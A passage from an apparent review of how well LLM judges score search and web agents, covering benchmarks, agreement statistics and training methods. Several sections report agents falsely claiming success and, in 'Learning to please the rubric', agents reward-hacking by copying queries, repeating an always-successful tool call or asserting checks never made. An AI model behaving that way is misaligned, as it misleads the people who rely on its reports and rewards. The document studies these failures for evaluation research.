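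The annotators verified checklists and explanations that models had already written, rather than scoring the runs from scratch. Two people who read the same persuasive explanation will often both accept it, so their agreement doesn't show that either would have reached that verdict alone. The five annotators also worked fast, each producing around 100 entries a day, or one every five minutes in an eight-hour day. The TELBench experts also began from models' proposals, but they read every run in full.

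Xiong and colleagues compare the judges' scores with the human annotations and find poor agreement on the search itself. The first two numeric columns below show correlations on the preferred run of each pair, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The last two show how often the judge scored the preferred run higher, first when prompted to invent its own criteria and then with *F2DR*.

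| Judge | Search score | Answer score | Own criteria | *F2DR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.31 | 0.50 | 63.6% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.64 | 62.9% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 59.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.45 | 59.6% | 68.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the highest correlation for the search score, at 0.42, while 12 of the 16 judges are below 0.12. Some of these correlations are low because the judge gives nearly every search full marks, which leaves little variation to correlate. That can't fully explain GPT-5's result, since its average search score on these runs was only 0.59. For most of these judges, the process score seems almost unrelated to what the annotators recorded.

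The preference results look better, but random guessing would get 50%, so GPT-5's 69.3% is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.39. Part of the gain over the simpler prompt may also come from the list of expected facts mentioned earlier.

The circularity mentioned earlier for DeepSeek-R1 also affects Qwen3-235B Thinking. Both models helped label the pairs, and they ranked first and second among the 16 judges. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the lists of expected facts. The third labelling model was an earlier version of Doubao, whose successor ranked only sixth, so the advantage may not extend to a whole family of models. It would still be safer to ignore the top two results, which leaves Qwen-Max as the best judge at 72.6%.

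Five experts reviewed the pairs blind and thought the preferred run was better in 1,070 cases, no different in 21 and worse in 13. The finished benchmark has 1,070 pairs, so the researchers apparently kept only those that the experts confirmed. But the experts' scoring scheme covers understanding of the user's intent, accuracy, usefulness, professionalism and suitability, which are mostly qualities of the answer. A judge could therefore match these preferences with little information about the search. When the researchers removed the search score from the total, Claude's accuracy fell by less than one point.

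### Experts and judges on web agents

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) followed more of the steps above, though mostly for agents that operate websites rather than search. Six web-agent researchers labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks. They recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent looped through actions that made no progress. The judges answered the same questions. On a subset of one agent's runs, a second annotator agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. Given that agent's success rate, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78.

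No judge reached 70% precision on success, so more than 30% of the runs that each one passed had failed. GPT-4o was the most precise judge, at 69.8%, and correctly identified 83.1% of the real successes. The published rates imply that it agreed with the experts on about 86% of the 1,106 test runs. This is close to the human figure of 89.3%, but its kappa is only about 0.66. Only about a quarter of the runs succeeded, so easy failures account for much of the agreement.

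The label for loops is the closest of the three to a search criterion. GPT-4o found 96.9% of the looping runs, and 80.4% of the runs it flagged did loop. GPT-4o mini, with the same prompt and input, found only 46.4%. Its recall for loops fell from 59.1% when it saw just the agent's actions and reasoning to 16.8% when it also received the text and a screenshot of the final page. The extra material may have distracted it from the sequence of actions.

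Of the five benchmarks, AssistantBench is the closest to multi-round search, because the agent starts from a search engine and looks for an answer on the open web. Only 8 of its 108 test runs succeeded. GPT-4o judged 9 runs successful and was right about 7, but 9 is too few to say much about its precision. The loop labels are more informative. The percentages imply that the experts saw loops in 50 runs. GPT-4o flagged about 70, including 48 of the 50, so about three in ten of its flags were wrong. If a rubric deducted points for loops, GPT-4o would penalize nearly every repetitive run, but also many runs without loops.

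Experts apparently found side effects in just 72 of the 1,106 test runs. GPT-4o flagged 92% of those runs, but only 7.7% of its flags were right, so it must have flagged more than three-quarters of all runs. A rubric line about a rare fault can therefore do more harm than good, even if the judge almost never misses the fault.

Lù and colleagues do not report how well human raters agreed on loops or side effects, so some of these "wrong" flags may be cases where two experts would also have disagreed. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better.

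### Why judges over-credit failed runs

Over-crediting means scoring a failed or faulty run as better than it was. Lù and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's errors as a judge and found that it often accepted the agent's account of what had happened. In one run, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a shop page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, all of the agent's attempts to apply a filter failed, but it reported success and the judge accepted the report.

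GPT-4o also missed details of the task. One user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart but didn't buy it, yet the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In a fourth case, the agent had the driving time the user wanted on its screen but reported that the task was impossible, and the judge still passed the run.

A judge can make the same mistakes when scoring search agents. An agent can write "I have confirmed that Forest Acres is in Richland County" when no passage mentions the county. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning before the evidence, or instead of it, will probably give credit for a check the agent never made.

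The damage depends on how often the agent really succeeds. If $p$ is the true success rate, $r$ the share of successes that the judge passes and $f$ the share of failures that it passes, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

For GPT-4o, $r$ is 0.83 and $f$ is about 0.13. With the agents' overall success rate of about 27%, the formula gives the 70% above. If a weak agent succeeded only 5% of the time, as it might early in training, the same error rates would give 25%, so three-quarters of the runs that a developer kept for training would be failures.

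Over-crediting can also change which agent comes out ahead. On WebArena, the experts put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's at 33.3%, while the judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. Subtracting the judge's average bias wouldn't fix this, because the bias differs between agents. The judge put the Qwen agent's overall success rate at 31.7%, compared with the experts' 22.3%, but its figure for the Llama 3.3 agent was 17.5%, close to the experts' 17.0%. Anyone who uses a judge to rank search agents should check it against human ratings for each agent separately.

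The benchmarks' own fixed-rule scripts had the opposite problem, marking only 55.9% of the successful runs as successful. In Lù and colleagues' example, a script rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because the rule required the park's name alone. So replacing the judge with code would not necessarily bring the scores closer to the experts'.

Tying each score to something the judge can observe can limit over-crediting. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of which values agents act on, uses rubric items with three levels, each describing a behaviour that the judge has to match to the run. For the county in the Levi Casey question, a search rubric could give 2 if a retrieved passage names it, 1 if the agent searched for it and found nothing, and 0 if the agent never searched. The agent's claim to have confirmed the county would then earn no points.

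Another remedy is to collect failed runs that the judge passed and write a criterion for each kind of mistake, such as "the order went through" for the cereal order. This works only if the new criteria also catch failures in runs that weren't used to write them. The new criteria can also make the judge too harsh, so the test set should include successful runs too.

### Judges that can look things up

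A judge may over-credit an answer because it has no way to check it. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi and colleagues compared judges that only read with judges that could also use tools. The search part of the benchmark has 61 tasks and 183 responses from the Gemini, Grok and Perplexity research agents. For the 52 "deep" tasks, which need several steps of reasoning, annotators wrote a rubric for each response and labelled every item. For the 9 "wide" tasks, which ask for long lists of facts, six models set the labels by majority vote.

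The scores below are F1, as percentages.

| Judge | Wide, no tools | Wide, with tools | Deep, no tools | Deep, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 60.8 | 65.9 | 68.4 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 62.9 | 82.1 |

Tools helped both models, and DeepSeek gained 19 points on the deep tasks. But DeepSeek had scored lowest of the 13 models tested without tools. The best, LongCat-Flash, reached 81.8 on the same tasks by reading alone.

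There is a reason to be careful with these scores. Eight of the 13 judges without tools scored between 80 and 82 on the deep tasks, although they come from six different companies. A judge that accepts every item gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

where $p$ is the share of items that are right. If 68% of the items were right, accepting everything would score 81. The cluster may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would see if many of the judges accepted almost everything. F1 ignores how many wrong items a judge correctly rejects, so a report on over-crediting should include that figure too.

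The wide labels have the same kind of circularity as *F2DR*, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both voted on the labels and served as judges. Voting on the labels doesn't seem to have helped them, as both scored about 66, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7 and Grok 4 at 69.2.

More importantly for a process rubric, *AJ-Bench* tests only whether a judge can verify an answer. The researchers extracted the relevant parts of each response before judging, and the human labels cover those parts, not the queries or the decision to stop. A judge with a search tool might also be better at telling whether a query failed because it was badly worded or because the page didn't exist, but *AJ-Bench* doesn't test this.

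### The four search criteria one by one

Use of evidence has the best human check of the four criteria, and stopping has probably the worst.

| Criterion | Closest check against people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Query clarity | Atomicity in *F2DR*, with a consistency of 0.91 | Annotators agreed with each other after seeing a model's reasons |
| Repetition | Loops in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, including 108 open-web runs | One label per run, for all kinds of browser action |
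| Use of evidence | 67 claims in *EG-GRPO*, with 91% accuracy | Covers finding a fact, not reading or applying it correctly |
| Stopping | Planning comprehensiveness in *F2DR*, with a consistency of 0.93 | The same as for query clarity, and it ignores late stopping |

CW-GRPO's check involves three of these criteria, but its labels combine them. The retrieval label covers both relevance and repetition, and the reasoning label covers both the use of evidence and the aim of the next query. A judge could therefore be weak on one half of a label and still reach 96%.

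The judge did less well in the test of Open Deep Research described earlier, where it disagreed with the human graders about efficiency on most runs. This doesn't contradict the high recall for loops, because efficiency covers more than repeated searches and that comparison used three score levels instead of a yes or no. But it suggests that judges agree with people more readily about whether a run contains repetition than about how many points to deduct for it.

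For the use of evidence, judges did far worse on TELBench's harder task than the 91% in *EG-GRPO*.

None of these studies compares a judge's scores for query clarity alone, or for stopping alone, with blind human ratings. Fan and colleagues score stopping separately, but without a human check. Query clarity and stopping also account for the largest differences between rubrics in the Levi Casey example, where one scheme deducts 3 points for a single "it" and another deducts nothing.

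### Planted faults

A planted fault gives the tester a known answer without needing human raters to agree on one. The tester takes a sound run, makes one change that should lower the score, and has the judge score both versions. Versions A and B of the Levi Casey run are such a pair.

BabelJudge plants faults in runs by cutting them short, padding them or altering their tool calls, then checks which version the judge prefers. For a search agent, a shortened run resembles stopping too early, a padded run resembles repetition or stopping too late, and an altered tool call can resemble a badly worded query.

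Cutting and padding are most useful together, because with only one of them, a preference for longer runs could pass for an ability to judge searches. A judge that always prefers the longer run will correctly choose the original over every shortened version, but will also wrongly choose every padded version over the original. Natural pairs carry the same risk. In *F2DR*'s benchmark, the preferred runs had slightly more planning rounds on average (3.63 against 3.45) and longer answers, so a preference for length would have helped a judge there.

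Each of the four criteria suggests an edit to a sound version of the Levi Casey run, one that also looks up the county:

| Criterion | Planted fault | Harmless edit for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Query clarity | Replace "Columbia, South Carolina" with "it" | Reword the query but keep the name |
| Repetition | Add a second search for the capital, with the same result | Add a search that confirms a doubtful fact |
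| Use of evidence | Have the agent name a county that the passage contradicts | Have it paraphrase the passage correctly |
| Stopping | Remove the county search and answer anyway | Remove a search that added nothing |

The harmless edits matter because a judge may react to any change. If it deducts as often for a harmless rewording as for a missing name, it isn't detecting unclear queries. The tester should also check which deduction the judge made, not just which run scored higher. A judge might mark down the run without a county search because that run is short, and this would count as a success if the tester compared only the scores.

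Looking at the deductions also avoids the floor problem described earlier. Versions A and B can both score 1 under AI-SearchPlanner's rubric, and the identical scores would suggest that the judge missed the unclear query even if it had found it.

Editing a run can leave traces that make the test too easy. If the tester deletes the search that identified Columbia, the next query mentions a city that the agent has no reason to know about, and the judge may notice that inconsistency rather than the missing search. Deleting from the end of a run causes less trouble. After a change in the middle, the tester can let the agent continue from that point, but the later rounds then change too, so the two runs differ by more than the planted fault.

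Planted faults are probably also more obvious than natural ones. It is easy to spot a query that uses a pronoun instead of a name, but harder to spot one that is slightly too broad for the information still needed. Most plain judges missed the early commitment in TELBench's snooker run, for example. A judge that misses planted faults is therefore unlikely to catch real ones, but human ratings are still needed even if it passes.

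## Whether process scores track correct answers and improve trained agents

Search researchers often validate process scores indirectly, by checking whether high-scoring runs end in correct answers or whether agents trained on the scores become more accurate. They do this because they rarely have enough human ratings to test a judge properly, but nearly always know which answers were right. It isn't obvious how closely process scores should track correctness, since a score that matched it perfectly would add nothing to the outcome score, while one unrelated to it would be hard to defend.

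### How SRR-Judge learned to rate steps

Zhang and colleagues built SRR-Judge to give each step of a search a single rating from 1 to 5, based on four criteria. Its input is the question and everything up to the current step, but not the reference answer.

| Criterion | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Clarity and conciseness | The reasoning is easy to follow and not redundant |
| Logical structure | The step fits the earlier ones and moves towards an answer |
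| Query appropriateness | The query matches the agent's intent; for a final answer, whether it is correct and faithful to the results |
| Coverage and room for improvement | The step addresses the main points, and little could be better |

For training labels, the researchers ran four models on 6,050 questions and had DeepSeek-V3.1 rate every step five times, keeping the majority rating. They then averaged the ratings in each run and discarded runs whose average conflicted with the correctness of the answer, using a correlation of 0.7 as the threshold. Only nine steps were rated 1, so they made 10,000 more by attaching an unrelated step to a run's history. Such steps are easy to spot, so the judge probably learned little from them about subtler faults. They fine-tuned QwQ-32B on the resulting data.

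### A correlation just under 0.5

The test used 3,736 runs by the same four models on questions from other datasets. It measured the point-biserial correlation, which relates a rating to a yes/no outcome:

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

$M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average ratings of correct and incorrect runs, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the ratings, and $p$ is the share of runs that were correct. SRR-Judge reached 0.479 for the average rating over a run and 0.495 for the rating of the last step. Both were the highest among the six judges tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which produced SRR-Judge's labels.

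A correlation of 0.479 would mean that a correct run outscored an incorrect one about 78% of the time, if half the runs were correct and the ratings of correct and incorrect runs followed bell curves of equal width. Part of the correlation may come from pooling the four agents. A stronger agent tends to write tidier steps and answer more questions correctly, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognising strong agents. Training methods that sample several runs per question need the judge to compare runs by the same agent on the same question, which is harder.

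Zhang and colleagues say that every judge's correlation with correctness stayed below 0.5 because correctness also depends on chance in the agent's exploration and, as in the real Levi Casey run, on what the search engine returns. These factors would keep the correlation below 1, but they don't explain why it should stop near 0.5. In TELBench, the error rates that experts found in failed and successful runs imply a correlation of about 0.65 between an error-free run and a correct answer. Those experts saw the reference answers and also counted errors in the final answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, SRR-Judge's own mistakes probably account for some of its shortfall.

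The filtering is a more serious problem. It removes runs that succeeded by luck and runs that failed despite a sound search, which are the runs where process and outcome differ. If DeepSeek had rated the invented Levi Casey run harshly for its repeated search and missing county, the filter would probably have dropped the run because its answer was right. A judge trained on the remaining runs can learn to predict success from signs such as a hard question or hesitant reasoning. Doing so would raise its score on the correlation test, because the test, like the filter, checks whether ratings match outcomes. SRR-Judge's lead over its teacher is therefore weak evidence that it grades searches better.

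The correlation rose from the first step to the last for every judge. This fits the same explanation, since by the end of a run there is often enough evidence to judge whether the agent has found something that satisfies the clues. The prompt also includes a question about whether a final answer is correct.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to identify an artist from clues about her father, her marriages and a school she had founded. It found Evelyne Porret, wrote that she matched all the clues, and then searched for her full name anyway. The judge rated this step 5 out of 5 and praised the successful verification, although the search would have counted against the agent under a stopping criterion.

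### Training on SRR-Judge's ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained one agent on runs selected only for correct answers and another on runs that SRR-Judge had also rated and refined by rewriting weak steps. The second agent scored higher on BrowseComp (15.1% vs. 13.9%), its Chinese counterpart (36.5% vs. 32.8%) and Xbench-DeepSearch (59.7% vs. 56.5%). Because the rewriting may have contributed, the gain can't be credited to the ratings alone.

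SRR-Judge's scores correlated more strongly with correctness than DeepSeek-V3.1's, but it did not guide an agent better overall. When each judge rated and rewrote the steps of an untrained QwQ-32B agent as it searched, the agent scored 11.3%, 29.1% and 58.0% on the three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 9.1%, 29.2% and 53.3% with SRR-Judge. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a much larger model and may write better queries.

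SRR-Judge's refinements also made a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V3.1, less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 20.7% to 17.0%, from 50.5% to 44.5% and from 67.7% to 62.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge can't yet supervise a model much stronger than itself. A developer would therefore have to retest the judge as the agent improves.

### AI-SearchPlanner: adding the score to the reward

Mei and colleagues add their judge's score, worth up to 0.5, to the outcome reward described earlier. The last column shows the range of possible totals.

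| Agent's answer | Simpler methods | Outcome reward | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Right | At least one right | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Wrong | Both wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Wrong | At least one right | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

A perfect process score can equal at most one step in this ranking. Within a single question, it can make up at most half the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. That difference is always a full point, because whether the simpler methods succeed doesn't depend on the agent.

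The researchers trained another agent without the process score to see whether the score helped. The table shows the share of questions each agent answered correctly.

| Dataset | With process score | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single-hop* | | | |
| Natural Questions | 0.674 | 0.686 | −0.012 |
| TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.813 | −0.013 |
| PopQA | 0.540 | 0.557 | −0.017 |
| *Multi-hop* | | | |
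| HotpotQA | 0.678 | 0.674 | +0.004 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.565 | 0.529 | +0.036 |
| MuSiQue | 0.355 | 0.327 | +0.028 |
| Bamboogle | 0.568 | 0.528 | +0.040 |
| **Average** | **0.597** | **0.588** | **+0.009** |

The process score helped on all four sets of multi-hop questions, which need several facts, and hurt slightly on the three single-hop sets. This is plausible because a rubric for multi-round planning can improve little when a question needs only one search. But the differences are small. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its gain is five more correct answers, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

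Two other results from the paper suggest that differences of this size may be noise. Mei and colleagues trained an agent on plain correctness plus the process score, without the adjustment for the simpler methods. That adjustment is the same for every run on a question, so it can't change which of two runs gets the higher reward. Yet removing it lowered the average to 0.506. The drop must come from either the scale of the rewards or chance. In another variant, they added a bonus of less than 0.01 per run for short searches, and the average rose to 0.606, as large an improvement as the process score brought.

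### CW-GRPO: sharing out credit

CW-GRPO uses the judge's labels without adding them to the reward. Wang and colleagues have the agent attempt each question four times and compare the runs only on whether the answer matches the reference. This gives each run an advantage $A$, positive if it did better than its group. Standard training applies $A$ equally to every round. In a successful run with $n$ search rounds, of which $m$ pass both of the judge's labels, CW-GRPO instead gives round $t$

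$$A_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n}{m}\,A & \text{if it passes both labels} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If no round passes, the general formula gives every round $A$, just as it would if the judge had passed them all. In a failed run, every round gets the same penalty, including any good searches.

In version B of the Levi Casey run, rounds 1, 2 and 4 should pass, so each receives $\tfrac{4}{3}A$ and the repeated search receives nothing. The final answer always receives the full $A$. Training would therefore stop reinforcing the repetition but would still reinforce answering without looking up the county.

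The total credit for the search rounds is fixed, so a run can't score higher than another by getting better labels from the judge. A mistaken label moves credit to the wrong round, but it can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

On 400 questions chosen for difficulty, CW-GRPO raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter agent from 29.88 to 31.38, a gain of about six questions. It raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter agent from 21.00 to 22.31. Adding process scores directly to the reward had mixed results. With the larger agent, two methods that did this scored 28.75 and 29.19, below the 30.19 of an agent trained on answers alone with the same type of algorithm. With the smaller agent, one of them nearly matched CW-GRPO.

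Both labels seem to matter. The larger agent scored 29.19 with only the reasoning label and 28.56 with only the retrieval label, both lower than with no judge. But the test is noisy. As the researchers varied how sharply the judge's labels redistributed credit, the score on the Natural Questions part went from 33.5 to 27.0, then 33.0, 27.0 and 35.5.

Using the judge also increased the GPU time needed for training by about two-thirds, from 8.8 hours on four GPUs to 11.7 hours on five.

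### ARBOR: criteria that change with the agent

When every run on a question gets the same outcome reward, comparing the runs gives the agent no training signal. This happened in 41% to 48% of the groups of runs in *ARBOR*'s experiments. *ARBOR* uses a process judge to tell those runs apart.

The method starts from groups in which some runs did better than others. A language model compares the best run with the worst and with the runner-up, then drafts criteria describing what the better run did differently. The method keeps a draft if it distinguishes between the runs in its group and the scores it produces don't correlate negatively with answer quality. Once eight drafts have accumulated, the model merges recurring ideas into general criteria and adds them to a pool of at most six. The most used criterion is whether the agent identifies the right person or thing by its standard name before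 searching for facts about it.

Two criteria from the pool are active at a time. The judge compares pairs of runs under each one, and a run gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If $s_i$ is its average score and $\bar{s}$ the group's average, the reward is

$$R_i = F_i + 0.1\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

where $F_i$ measures word overlap with the reference answer. Negative process terms count for only a quarter as much. The method retires a criterion when it no longer separates runs, as happens once the agent has mastered the behaviour, or when its scores start to correlate negatively with answer quality.

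That last rule has the same weakness as SRR-Judge's filter. If agents that guess Richland County usually score better than agents that admit they found no evidence for it, a criterion requiring evidence could correlate negatively with answer quality. The method would then discard that criterion.

The factor of 0.1 does little to limit the judge's influence when the outcomes are identical. Suppose two runs both give a wrong answer, and the judge scores one 0.6 and the other 0.4. Their rewards differ by about 0.01, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a right answer and a wrong one. The judge's scores then determine the whole update. This is most common in failed groups, where process scoring created a difference in 54% to 61% of cases. *ARBOR* compares whole runs, so it doesn't have to blame single rounds as CW-GRPO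 would, but it still relies on the judge to identify which failed run was better.

The results support taking that risk. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of multi-hop questions. "Fixed rubric" means criteria written in advance for each question, based on its reference answer, and "no memory" means criteria drafted from the runs but used only once.

| Agent size | Answers only | Fixed rubric | No memory | ARBOR |
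|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 55.6 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| 8 billion | 56.9 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 62.8 |

ARBOR raised scores by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points over training on answers alone, while the fixed rubric lowered the largest agent's score by 4.1 points. The same model supplied the process scores and graded these answers, so the researchers checked for favouritism by regrading the answers with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They still found gains of 3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points. The figures average five evaluations of each trained agent, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

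Da Costa and Souza Filho report a larger gain, of up to 5.7 points, but they ran each experiment once, and only the agent with process rewards started from a model fine-tuned to grade searches.

Most of these questions need only a few searches. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) criticizes three earlier process-reward methods for this. None of the three covered BrowseComp-style tasks, which involve dozens of search and browsing steps. SRR-Judge is the exception here because its tests include BrowseComp, but its agents could take at most 20 steps.

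### Learning to please the rubric

An agent in training can raise its process score by searching better or by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. The random error largely averages out over many runs. But if the judge tends to credit an agent for writing "I have confirmed the county", training will make that sentence more common, whether or not the agent looked.

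An incomplete rubric has a similar effect even if the judge applies it perfectly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models for medical consultations on a rubric. Coverage of the rubric's items rose by five points, while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. The same judge scored both, and the harm showed only on criteria kept out of training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a deep-research agent on rubric scores for its final answer, argues that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's bias. They probably do, but they can still omit something important.

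There are few measured cases of search agents exploiting their reward. The clearest is in *SAGE* (2025), where agents learned to rewrite search queries and were rewarded based on the results. They soon learned to copy the original query, which earned a high reward because the search engine already handled it well, so the researchers had to add a penalty for copying. However, that reward didn't come from a rubric judge.

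In a more extreme case, the slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* (2026) received a bonus of 0.01 for every successful step. It ended up calling a single review tool over and over, because that tool always reported success. Its average reward rose throughout. The paper attributes this behavior to the bonus and the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model. *ARBOR* and da Costa and Souza Filho also trained without that penalty.

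AI-SearchPlanner may contain a milder case. The agent trained on plain correctness and the process score got almost the same results as two variants that searched exactly once per question (averages of 0.506 and 0.510). The rubric deducts points for each faulty round, so a single clean query is a safe way to score well, and this agent may have learned to search less. But AI-SearchPlanner doesn't report how many rounds the agent took.

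Several designs limit the damage. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a capped bonus for search effort, but only if the answer earns some credit. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes unnecessary searches only when the answer is fully correct. These conditions stop an agent from earning reward for a busy but useless search, but they also give up what ARBOR gains from failed runs, and they still let the agent earn reward for lucky successes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the agent's target keeps changing. Its tests cover medical and scientific answers, not searches.

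### Judging a judge by the agent it trains

If an agent becomes more accurate after training with a process judge, the scores helped overall on the questions tested, but they could still have been wrong about many individual rounds. A judge that always missed vague queries but usually caught repetition might well improve an agent. A judge that had learned to predict which runs would succeed might also improve one, but its scores would do little to help a developer find out what went wrong in a particular run.

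A lack of improvement in accuracy is equally hard to interpret. A judge could correctly identify every repeated search, and the agent could learn to avoid them, but this might only reduce the number of searches without producing more correct answers. Da Costa and Souza Filho saw a similar change alongside their gain in accuracy. In the agent trained only on answers, 18% of errors came from exceeding the limit on steps or text, apparently because it was searching in loops. Training with process rewards almost eliminated those errors.

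Comparing different judges in otherwise identical training gives better evidence. *ARBOR* comes closest with its fixed rubric, which shows that the content of the criteria matters, not just the presence of a process score. CW-GRPO's tests with one label removed support the same conclusion. A stricter control, which none of these studies reports, would shuffle the judge's labels among the rounds of each successful run while keeping the numbers of good and bad labels the same. If the agent improved just as much with shuffled labels, the judge's accuracy couldn't explain the improvement.

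Process scores rose during training for both CW-GRPO's and AI-SearchPlanner's agents, but this is even weaker evidence, because each agent's scores came from the same judge used to train it. *ARBOR* used an independent judge only to grade the final answers. To find out whether the searches themselves had improved, researchers would need people to rate runs from before and after training without knowing which were which, using some criteria that the agent was never trained on.
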